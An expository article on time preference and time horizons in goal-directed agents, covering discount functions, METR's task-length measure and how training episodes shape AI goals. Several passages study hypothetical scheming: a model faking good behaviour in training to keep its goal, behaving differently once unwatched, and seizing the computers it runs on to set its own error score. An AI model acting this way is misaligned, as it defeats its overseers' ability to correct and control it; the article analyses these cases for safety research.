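# Time horizons and long-term preference in goal-directed agents: definitions and measures

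## What it means for an agent to prefer later outcomes

Long-term preference is the importance an agent attaches to distant outcomes relative to near ones. Two agents may both want money, for example, but one values money next year almost as much as money now, while the other hardly values it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the subject in economics to 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae attributed differences in wealth between nations to differences in a psychological factor he called the "effective desire of accumulation". Computer scientists also had to consider how agents weigh outcomes over time when they began to build programs that learn from reward, since such a program needs a rule for comparing reward now with reward later.

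Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are interested in long-term preference because it affects the harm a system could do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that a myopic system, which gives no weight to anything beyond a short time limit, poses different risks from a system able to scheme across long horizons. Some researchers argue that only an AI system with long-term goals would gain enough from a takeover to justify attempting it.

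### Acting for outcomes

A goal-directed agent is a system whose behaviour we can predict well by assuming that it chooses actions for their outcomes. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a thing when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, an observer can predict every move by assuming that it wants cheese, but can do no better than chance without that assumption. A mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five is still goal-directed, but less so, and MacDermott and colleagues provide a formula for the Degree of goal-directedness. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

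Other definitions start from preference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) does not qualify if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does if its designers make one category count double. A language model that has learned only to match human text does not qualify either, but developers usually train it further on instructions and human feedback, which typically gives it goals. The predictive definition is easier to use than this one for comparing horizons, because it applies even to a system whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

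An outcome is, roughly, a way the world turns out, which can be described without mentioning the action that led to it. An agent that acts for the sake of an outcome will change its action when a different one leads to that outcome. Suppose a farmer will not sell grain on a Sunday. If the farmer's religion forbids the sale itself, the farmer values abstaining for its own sake, and no change in Monday's price will matter. But if the farmer is waiting because Monday's buyers pay more, staying closed is only a means to a better price, and the farmer would sell on Sunday if Monday's price fell below Sunday's.

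A thermostat does badly by that standard. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further. Levine places the thermostat low on a scale of agency, below a chess engine, and places above both a human who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades.

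The definition has to limit what counts as an "outcome", however, because otherwise it covers everything. Decision theorists often let utility, the number that expresses how good something is for the agent, attach to a whole history of the world, including the agent's actions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theorem concerns an agent choosing among lotteries over such histories. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, does not abruptly reverse a preference when a probability changes slightly, and keeps its ranking of two lotteries when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Then the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not restrict what that function depends on. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, points out that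 whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. Even the pious farmer then counts as a maximiser, of a function that assigns lower utility to every history with a Sunday sale in it. A preference about time has content only if utility attaches to things that happen at dates, such as money received on Friday, and not to the agent's own actions.

### Utility over dated outcomes

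The usual way of doing this is the discounted-utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in a five-page article in 1937. Write c₀ for what the agent gets now, c₁ for what it gets one step from now, and so on, and u(c) for how good it is to get c at the moment of getting it. The value today of the whole sequence is

U = D(0)·u(c₀) + D(1)·u(c₁) + D(2)·u(c₂) + …

The discount function D(t) is the weight an agent gives now to a unit of value that arrives after delay t. Only the ratios between the weights affect choice, so economists fix the scale by setting D(0) = 1, as Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) do in *Measuring Time Preferences*. If D(5) = 0.6, a unit of value due in five days counts as 0.6 units today.

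Samuelson also supposed that the weight falls by the same proportion at every step. Discounting is then exponential, D(t) = γ^t, and the constant ratio γ is the discount factor. Economists more often quote a discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). Someone who finds 100 widgets now exactly as good as 120 widgets in a year has, on the simplest reading, a yearly discount rate of 20 per cent and a yearly discount factor of about 0.83. How heavily a given γ discounts the future depends on the length of the step. An outcome a year away keeps 95 per cent of its weight if γ = 0.95 per year, but less than a hundred-millionth if γ = 0.95 per day.

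Adding up value date by date is a substantive assumption. It rules out caring about the pattern of good and bad days beyond what the weights dictate, and the usual form of the model also rules out any effect of one day's consumption on the enjoyment of another's. Samuelson did not believe this of people. In the original article he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum, and he later remarked that the wine he drank yesterday would affect how he ranked wine against milk today. Frederick and colleagues concluded from several decades of experiments that virtually every assumption of the model fails for people in at least some situations. The model therefore describes people poorly, but it is still used as a common language for stating exactly what two agents disagree about when they disagree only about time.

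The discount factor γ removes an ambiguity in the phrase "prefers later outcomes". An agent with γ = 1 is indifferent to timing and takes the larger amount whenever it comes. An agent with γ above 1 prefers to receive a good thing later simply because it is later, so it would delay a meal even if it gained nothing else by waiting. This preference is mathematically possible over a finite stretch of time, and people show something similar with sequences, since most prefer a job whose wages rise to an otherwise identical job whose wages fall. In nearly all of the literature, however, a long-term agent is one that discounts little and is therefore patient, meaning that it is willing to give up value sooner for more value later.

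### The crop

The simplest test of patience is a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, called a smaller-sooner / larger-later choice. The best-known case is the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiment, in which nursery-school children could have one marshmallow at once or two if they waited for the experimenter to come back. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the same form for language models. Each option pairs a reward with a delay, and the agent multiplies each reward by the weight for its delay and picks the option with the higher product.

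Suppose an agent holds a crop that it can sell today for 10 units of value or in t days for x units. Twenty units are twice as good as 10, and nothing else depends on the choice. The agent waits if D(t)·x is greater than 10.

Suppose the later price is 15 and the delay is five days. An agent with γ = 0.9 per day gives day five a weight of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The later sale is worth 15 × 0.59 = 8.9 to it today, which is less than today's price of 10, so it sells now. An agent with γ = 0.95 gives day five a weight of 0.774, so the same sale is worth 15 × 0.774 = 11.6 to it, and it waits. The two agents want the same thing, face the same prices and make no mistakes. They choose differently only because their values of γ differ. Other prices for the same five-day delay give the following results.

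| Price on day 5 | Worth today, γ = 0.9 | Choice | Worth today, γ = 0.95 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.1 | sells | 9.3 | sells |
| 15 | 8.9 | sells | 11.6 | waits |
| 20 | 11.8 | waits | 15.5 | waits |

An observer can therefore learn little about an agent's discount factor from a single choice. An agent with a daily discount factor γ of about 0.922 would value 15 units in five days the same as 10 today. If an agent turns down the 15, the observer learns only that its γ is below that figure, and only if the observer knows that the agent discounts exponentially and sees the offer as described.

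### Waiting for other reasons

Keeping or selling the crop does not by itself show how much an agent cares about day five. Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, the narrower preference for immediate over delayed utility. The discount function D(t) should express only time preference, the weight an agent gives to value that does arrive.

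Interest rates are the most familiar complication. A discount rate describes how an agent trades value across dates, while Cohen and colleagues describe an interest rate as a return on savings or a cost of borrowing. Suppose the units are money and the agent can lend and borrow freely at 5 per cent a day. The impatient agent with γ = 0.9 should keep the crop, because it can borrow about 11.75 today against the 15 it will receive on day five, which is more than the 10 it would get by selling today. At 9 per cent a day, even a perfectly patient agent should sell, since 10 units lent out grow to 15.4 by day five. The choice depends on whether the market rate is above or below the break-even rate of about 8.4 per cent, and not on γ.

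People do not behave quite like this. When the United States armed forces shrank, over 60,000 service members had to choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. One grade with nine years of service was offered $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The yearly payments were worth more to anyone with a discount rate below roughly 17.5 per cent, and the interest rate was 7 per cent. Yet over half of the officers and more than 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. That looks like strong impatience, although some of them may have been unable to borrow at 7 per cent, and inflation would have reduced the real value of the yearly payments.

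Risk can affect an agent's choices in exactly the same way as discounting. Suppose an agent does not discount but believes that the crop has a 5 per cent chance of rotting each day. The chance that the crop lasts five days is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, so the agent values the later sale at 11.6 and waits, just as the agent with γ = 0.95 did. If the daily chance of rot rises to 10 per cent, it sells immediately. The agent's choice between these two sales therefore cannot show whether it is discounting or allowing for risk. In people, the two motives are hard to distinguish even when an experimenter promises that the later reward is certain. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered Dutch respondents 100 florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82 per cent took the immediate sum. When each sum had only a 50 per cent chance of being paid, 39 per cent did. The delay was the same in both versions, so much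 of the apparent impatience was probably a preference for certainty.

The assumption that the units measure value also matters. If the 10 and the 15 were sacks of grain, and each further sack did the agent less good than the one before, 15 sacks would be worth less than 1.5 times as much as 10. If value is the square root of the number of sacks, the patient agent compares 3.16 today with 0.774 × 3.87, or 3.00, for the later offer, and it sells today. An observer who counted sacks would infer a discount factor below 0.922, although the agent's actual factor is 0.95.

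An agent may also keep the crop because its owner told it to wait until day five, a reason with no close parallel in the economists' list. If it obeys for the sake of obeying, it is like the farmer who shuts on Sundays, and it would keep the crop whether the later price was 9 or 15. If it obeys to win the owner's approval this evening, it acts for an outcome, but a near one. The agent does not value the later sale itself in either case, and its behaviour would probably change once the owner withdrew the order or stopped watching.

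### Degree, ranking and kind

For an exponential discounter, the discount factor is a natural measure of the degree of long-term preference. An agent whose discount weights fall steeply over the first week and gently after that has no single discount factor, so one has to choose another feature of the curve, such as the delay within which most of the total weight falls.

Some pairs of agents can be ranked by long-term preference. An agent with γ = 0.95 waits whenever an agent with γ = 0.9 does, whatever the delay or the size of the rewards, because 0.95^t is larger than 0.9^t for any positive t. But if one agent gives more weight than another to next week and less to next year, it is unclear which is more long-term, and there may be no answer.

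The last question is whether agents that consistently prefer the long term differ in kind from those that do so only occasionally, or differ only in how high the later price must be before they wait. The agent with γ = 0.9 sells when the later price is 15 and waits when it is 20, so an observer who saw only the second choice might call it patient. An agent with γ = 1 waits for any price above 10, however long the delay.

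## Different things called a time horizon

When someone says an AI system has a time horizon of a week, they may mean that it can finish a job that takes a person a week, or that it cares about nothing that happens more than a week from now. These are separate properties, and writers on AI use the same phrase, or a similar one, for at least three other lengths of time.

The preference horizon is how far ahead outcomes still matter to an agent for their own sake. If the agent's discount function falls smoothly, there is no definite cutoff, so any single number for this horizon depends on a convention. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent works out the consequences of its actions. An episode is the period over which training rewards or penalises a model for the results of an action, so its length is a property of the training. The task-completion time horizon is the length of task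 that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Goal persistence is how long an agent keeps a goal, whatever the goal is about. Experimenters study it by checking whether an agent drifts from an assigned goal over a long run.

### Four cases

Goal persistence is how long an agent keeps a goal, while preference horizon is how far ahead the outcomes it cares about are. A chess player who has played ten-minute games for forty years, and in chess has only ever cared about winning the current game, has kept one goal all that time, but the goal has never concerned anything more than ten minutes away. Someone who resolves every January to save for a retirement thirty years off, and forgets about it by February, has a long preference horizon and little goal persistence.

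Suppose a system's only goal is to hand in a good ten-year plan for a company this afternoon, because its developers graded each plan on the day they received it. To write a good plan, it has to predict what the company's rivals will do in year eight. But it has no preference about whether the company still exists by then, and it would not accept a lower grade today to make the plan succeed. The opposite case is a worker who puts a tenth of every wage into a fund for great-grandchildren and never works out what effect the money will have.

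An agent could also finish a week-long programming job while caring only about its next step. Its developers might have trained it only on single steps that take minutes. It makes one failing test pass, reads the next item on a list, and repeats. Because someone put the list in the right order, these steps complete the job even though the agent has no preference about the final result.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, and the model learns to want as many as possible over all time. Suppose it keeps this goal for as long as it runs.

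| Case | Preference horizon | Planning horizon | Episode | Task-completion time horizon | Goal persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | ten minutes | ten minutes | – | – | forty years |
| Plan writer | this afternoon | ten years | one day | – | this afternoon |
| Next-step worker | minutes | minutes | minutes | one week | minutes |
| Coin collector | unlimited | – | ten minutes | – | as long as it runs |

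A dash means that the case does not specify that length. Any two columns differ widely in at least one row, so none of the five lengths can substitute for another.

### How METR measures task length

The best-known of these lengths is the task-completion time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new shorter tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. METR then had each AI model attempt each of these tasks around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

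The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from certain success to certain failure, to each model's results against the logarithm of the human time. One way of writing the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Suppose that h is two hours and β is 1. The model then completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is half an hour.

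Epoch AI's page misleadingly describes the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete. The model in this example fails half of its two-hour tasks but completes some eight-hour ones. The horizon and the task lengths are the times humans need, not how long the model works, which may be far less.

The 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. Newer models have come close to the limit of what those tasks can measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs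 from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only guessed how long a human would take. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November, adding tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Results were much worse on tasks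 where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

These time horizons are harder to compare than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which models manage much shorter pieces of real work, and in which OpenAI's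 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

### Ability and preference

Naam and METR disagree about models' capabilities, and neither measures what models care about. A test of patience has to offer a choice between less now and more later, and METR's tasks do not. METR gives the model a goal and scores the result, so a patient agent and a myopic one that both submit the right answer get the same score. Motivation does affect the score in one respect, since a model that could do a task but gave up halfway would fail it. A long task-completion time horizon is therefore some evidence of goal persistence, at least until the task is done.

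The conditions of the test can also change the number greatly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it had to answer without a chain of thought, the reasoning that such models normally write out before they answer. The estimate is rough and the tasks were not METR's, so it is not directly comparable with a horizon of a working week. Taking away a person's scratch paper would make them worse at long problems without making them care less about next year, and the same is presumably true of taking away a model's chain of thought.

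### What training rewards

Developers often call one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot an "episode", because they give the reward when it ends. Carlsmith calls such a natural-seeming unit the intuitive episode. He distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the span after an action over which training actively penalises the model for ignoring the action's consequences. The incentivized episode is the one that matters for a model's goals. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, it may be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, since no later result can affect the model.

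The intuitive and the incentivized episode can differ without the developers noticing. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. If training really concerns one day at a time, the agent should learn to take the 1 unit. It does learn this under simple policy-gradient training, which strengthens whichever actions earned more within the episode. David Krueger and colleagues (2020) also tried Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the reward that each action brings. They had set it to ignore later episodes, yet some of their agents learned to give the reward away almost 90 per cent of the time. According to Carlsmith, an agent that usually gives has usually also given the day before, so it receives those 10 units on most of the days when it gives and comes to associate giving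 with high reward.

Selection among whole models can also lengthen the incentivized episode. *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical group of 100 AI stamp collectors that earn a reward each evening for that day's stamps. Every fifty days, the developers overwrite the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best. A collector that gives up a few stamps on Monday to get many more on Tuesday earns less reward on Monday, but it is less likely to be overwritten.

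Even when the developers know the exact length of the incentivized episode, the model's preference horizon may be longer. If the episode lasts ten minutes, a model that wants coins only for those ten minutes can earn the same reward as one that wants coins for ever. Training then does not directly favour either goal, and other factors may determine which one the model learns, such as the simplicity of a goal without a deadline. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for the effects of their actions in a trillion years, yet has produced some people who care about those effects.

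Training discourages a longer-term goal when pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. A model that passed up coins now to get more next month would earn less reward in its ten-minute episode, unless it behaved well during training only to keep its goal. The same holds for episodes of a month or a year, and Carlsmith takes this as the basic reason not to expect goals that extend past the episode. He still suspects that long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because they get a model used to thinking about distant consequences, though he calls part of this intuition "very hazy".

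Developers may also create such goals on purpose. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year to judge each action, so it might reward the model today for actions that seem likely to be profitable. The model may learn to pursue next year's profit, or only to impress the assessor. If the assessor is good at predicting profit and hard to fool, both goals would lead to the same actions, so the assessor would have trouble telling which one the model had learned.

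### Myopic training and myopic cognition

*Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training, where rewards cover only a short span, from myopic cognition, where the agent itself gives no weight to anything later. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. The post describes an agent with myopic cognition as having "a time discount rate of zero", which can mislead readers who know economics, where a discount rate of zero means perfect patience. The intended meaning is a discount factor of zero.

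Its main example is a button that gives the agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes 10 away in the next. An agent with myopic cognition should press it, and one that looks two episodes ahead should not. But a myopic agent might have reason not to press, even though it cares only about its own episode. Suppose it is one of a long line of near-copies and assumes they all decide alike. If they all press, it gains 1 but loses 10 to its predecessor's press, for a total of −9, whereas it gets 0 if they all refrain. Now suppose instead that a press takes 10 units from every agent after the thousandth episode, and that the agent does not know which episode it is in. Pressing then lowers its expected reward if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past the thousandth.

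Training might lengthen a preference horizon because a longer horizon raises short-term reward. *Non-myopia stories* describes a stamp collector that wants only blue stamps, although its training rewards stamps of every colour. If it cares only about today, it passes up red stamps and scores badly. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it has a reason to collect every colour until training ends, so that training does not change its goal, and to collect blue ones afterwards. Training could fix the low score by correcting the goal, but extending the model's concern into the future may be the easier change. This is a thought experiment, and it requires a model that understands its own training.

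### Does doing long tasks require caring about the long term?

Some alignment researchers hold that being able to finish long tasks is nearly the same thing as wanting something. Long tasks bring unexpected obstacles, and a system that changed its target at each one would rarely finish. A system that finishes reliably must therefore keep returning to the same target, and on this view "wanting" means nothing more than that. If an item on the next-step worker's list turns out to be impossible on the third day, for example, somebody has to rewrite the list with the end of the job in mind. It does not follow that the target will be the one the developers intended. Evolution gave people desires that used to lead to children, but people now use birth control to satisfy some of those desires without having children.

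This is a good argument for goal persistence, but a weaker one for long-term preference. An agent that keeps returning to a target for a week has to care about the result at the end of that week, but it need not care about what happens afterward. For example, a builder might persist until a house is finished, then never think about it again after handing over the keys.

An argument from 2026 starts instead from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Language models first learn to continue human text, which does not reward them for changing what happens later. Reinforcement learning credits each action with its contribution to the final reward. If the reward follows after one step, that credit depends mostly on the action itself, but over thousands of steps it depends mostly on what the action led to. A model that gets a larger share of its training this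 way, on longer and more varied tasks, should therefore act increasingly for distant results, which is a reason to expect its preference horizon to grow towards the length of the episode. Any growth beyond that depends on how the model generalises, and Carlsmith offers only a hazy intuition about this.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that AI systems will be most useful with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if people can judge its product when it arrives, such as a bridge design that engineers can test before anyone builds it. A ten-year company strategy doesn't meet this definition, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. They give two reasons why AI would gain less from long-term goals. The first is that prediction gets harder further into the future, as in weather forecasting, until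 even the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. The second is that learning from distant rewards is difficult. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, only about 0.7 per cent of 500-step attempts reach the reward.

They also doubt that short-term training would reliably produce long-term goals. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of human text. If its goal were accuracy over a whole passage of its own writing, it could start repeating "blah". The first few would be poor predictions, but after ten or so the next "blah" would be almost certain. GPT-3 writes long passages but does not do this.

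When the essay was written, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and simple settings. That is no longer true, and Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. But a program can check the answers in both fields, and models still do poorly where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, which is roughly the pattern Barak and Edelman expected.

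Much of the later debate concerns whether people can get long-term results from a system that cares only about the present request. They could ask it every hour which action would now do most for the company, and a system that answers well for one goal could answer equally well for another. Those who think a system with this ability would also have long-term goals reply that nobody can write out a whole plan in advance for a chaotic world, since it would need a branch for every possible surprise, so the planner has to keep running and adjusting the plan. Their critics answer that a planner can run all year and still want only to give a good answer each hour. A human reviewer might rate each hour's work by how well it seems to serve a six-month objective, and the system would then probably learn to please the reviewer. It is not known how much worse this system would perform than one rewarded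 for the six-month result itself. If the difference is large, developers will have less reason to accept short-term goals.

The exchange over Barak and Edelman's essay also produced a case in which a short preference horizon is not enough for safety. A system learns to write long-term plans by imitating human ones, but its only goal is a low number in the memory location that records its error in the current episode. It writes good plans because that usually keeps the number low, and it never schemes to gain power later. But if its ordinary work one day gives it control of the computers it runs on, it can seize them and set the number itself before the episode ends.

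## Putting a number on one agent's horizon

Even when we know an agent's discount function exactly, three common conventions for turning it into a single horizon can give very different answers.

### Four discount functions

The easiest function to summarise is a fixed cut-off, where D(t) = 1 for delays below H steps and D(t) = 0 for delays of H steps or more. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe two versions. An agent with a constant horizon cares only about the next H steps, so its cut-off moves forward as time passes. An agent with a fixed lifetime cares only about what happens before a certain date, so its horizon shrinks as the date approaches. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead resemble the constant-horizon agent, although their cut-off limits planning rather than preference.

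Exponential discounting, D(t) = γ^t, comes from Samuelson's 1937 article. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, notes that the article was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's later dominance largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula.

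The psychologist James Mazur proposed the hyperbolic function D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) in 1987, after experiments in which pigeons chose between rewards of different sizes and delays. A larger k means steeper discounting. If k = 1, a reward one step away has half the weight of an immediate one, but a reward 101 steps away has 99 per cent of the weight of one 100 steps away. *Function-coherent gambles* (Wheeler, 2025) gives the corresponding discount rate as k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its preference between two rewards merely because both have come closer. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fits the same curve to the choices of language models.

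Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced quasi-hyperbolic discounting in 1968 to describe how much people care about later generations. It gives rewards at successive time steps the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Each further step multiplies the weight by δ, as in exponential discounting, while β, which is between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. According to Frederick and colleagues, Jon Elster first applied the function to individual decisions in 1979. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, named it and used it to explain why people put savings where they cannot easily get at them. With the values Laibson plots, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the first step of delay removes about 41 per cent of a reward's weight, and each later step removes 1 per cent of what is left.

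### Three horizons for an exponential agent

One way to get a horizon is to add up all the weights. Write S for the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same sum without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and

S = 1/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 the sum is 100. One unit of value at every step forever is therefore worth as much to this agent as 100 units today. Lattimore and Hutter mention another reading, in which the agent does not discount at all but dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. With a 1 per cent chance of death per step, it collects 100 rewards on average.

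The half-life is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight. Setting γ^t = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives t = ln 0.5 / ln γ, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

The effective horizon comes from general reinforcement learning, which studies idealised agents that must learn how to act in an unknown environment. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes Γ_t for the total weight on step t and all later steps, and chooses a small share ε. The effective horizon at step t is the smallest number of steps n for which

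Γ_{t+n} / Γ_t ≤ ε.

This means that at most a share ε of the agent's remaining discount weight lies n or more steps ahead. For an agent that discounts exponentially, Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), so the ratio Γ_{t+n}/Γ_t is γ^n for every t. It is at most ε when n ≥ ln ε / ln γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 458.2, which rounds up to 459 steps.

Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that we scale the value of a plan so that the best possible plan scores 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) points out that ignoring all rewards beyond the effective horizon then changes a plan's value by at most ε. An agent with γ = 0.99 could ignore all rewards from step 459 on and misjudge no plan by more than 0.01. The effective horizon is better understood as how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes it as how far ahead the agent can plan while still taking into account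 all but a share ε of the available reward, but the weights alone do not determine how well an agent can predict.

The same agent thus has a horizon of 100, 69 or 459 steps, depending on how much of the total weight the definition leaves beyond the horizon. Half of the weight lies beyond step 69, about 37 per cent beyond step 100 (the horizon given by 1/(1 − γ)), and 1 per cent beyond step 459.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) sets ε at one half, which gives the half-life for an exponential agent, and calls 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon". Its introduction gives the effective horizon as roughly ln γ⁻¹, but this must be a slip, since that value is about 0.01 steps for γ = 0.99 and shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. The paper's table gives the correct formula, ln 2 / ln γ⁻¹.

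### Other curves

If an agent discounts exponentially, we can convert any of these figures into the others. For example, its effective horizon at 1 per cent is always about 6.6 times its half-life. These conversions don't hold for other discount functions.

| Discount function | Total weight | Delay at which weight is half or less | Effective horizon, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, H = 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
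| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 60.4 | 19 | 458 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | infinite | 1 | infinite |

The fixed cut-off and the exponential function have the same total weight, but the exponential function spreads it over a much longer period. The quasi-hyperbolic agent is far more impatient than the exponential one when a reward is available immediately, but their effective horizons differ by only one step. The factor β shrinks all later weights by the same proportion, so it hardly changes how the total weight is spread over time.

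The hyperbolic agent is the strangest. It halves the value of a reward for one step's delay, and up to a delay of 643 steps it gives every later reward less weight than the exponential agent does. But its weights have no finite sum. With k = 1 they are

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + …

The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/4. The next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/8, and so do the next eight. This pattern continues as the groups double in length, so the sum grows without limit. The same is true for other values of k, since 1/(1 + kt) is never less than 1/(1 + k) times 1/t. However many early steps we leave out, the remaining weight is infinite, so it never falls to 1 per cent of the total.

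Leike avoids this case by requiring every discount function to have a finite sum. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the hyperbolic weights to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite. With k = 1 and a power of 1.1, the weight on the next step falls only from 0.5 to 0.47, but the effective horizon drops from infinity to about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ steps. With a power of 2, it is 61 steps. Stopping the sum at a final step does not give a stable answer either. The hyperbolic agent's effective horizon is about 930 steps if its life ends after 1,000 steps, and about 866,000 if its life ends after a million.

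An agent's horizon may also change with age, which is why Leike's definition refers to a step t. If an agent gives each step t of its life the weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the total weight from step t on is 1/t. Half of that total lies beyond the next t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter finds this weighting attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and he remarks that people seem not to plan for many more years than they have already lived. That comparison depends on setting ε at one half, because at ε = 0.01 a sixty-year-old with these weights would have a horizon of 5,940 years.

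### Agents that do not discount

As γ approaches 1, all three horizons of an exponential agent grow without limit. When γ equals 1 and rewards continue forever, many different plans have the same infinite total reward. Lattimore and Hutter allow undiscounted agents only in environments where expected future reward shrinks towards zero, so the totals stay finite.

Another solution is to maximise average reward, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)/m, as the number of steps m goes to infinity. Rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect this limit, so the agent would accept a thousand bad years for a tiny permanent improvement afterwards, but it would also have no reason to collect an extra reward today. The limit may also not exist. In Hutter's example, good and bad periods alternate and each lasts twice as long as the one before, so the running average swings between about one third and two thirds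 forever.

An agent that doesn't discount can also wait forever. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single prize at any step k. The prize is worth (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. An agent that maximizes its average reward over m steps waits until step m. As m goes to infinity, the wait does too, and the agent ends up with nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 collects the prize at step 10 or 11, which have equal discounted value.

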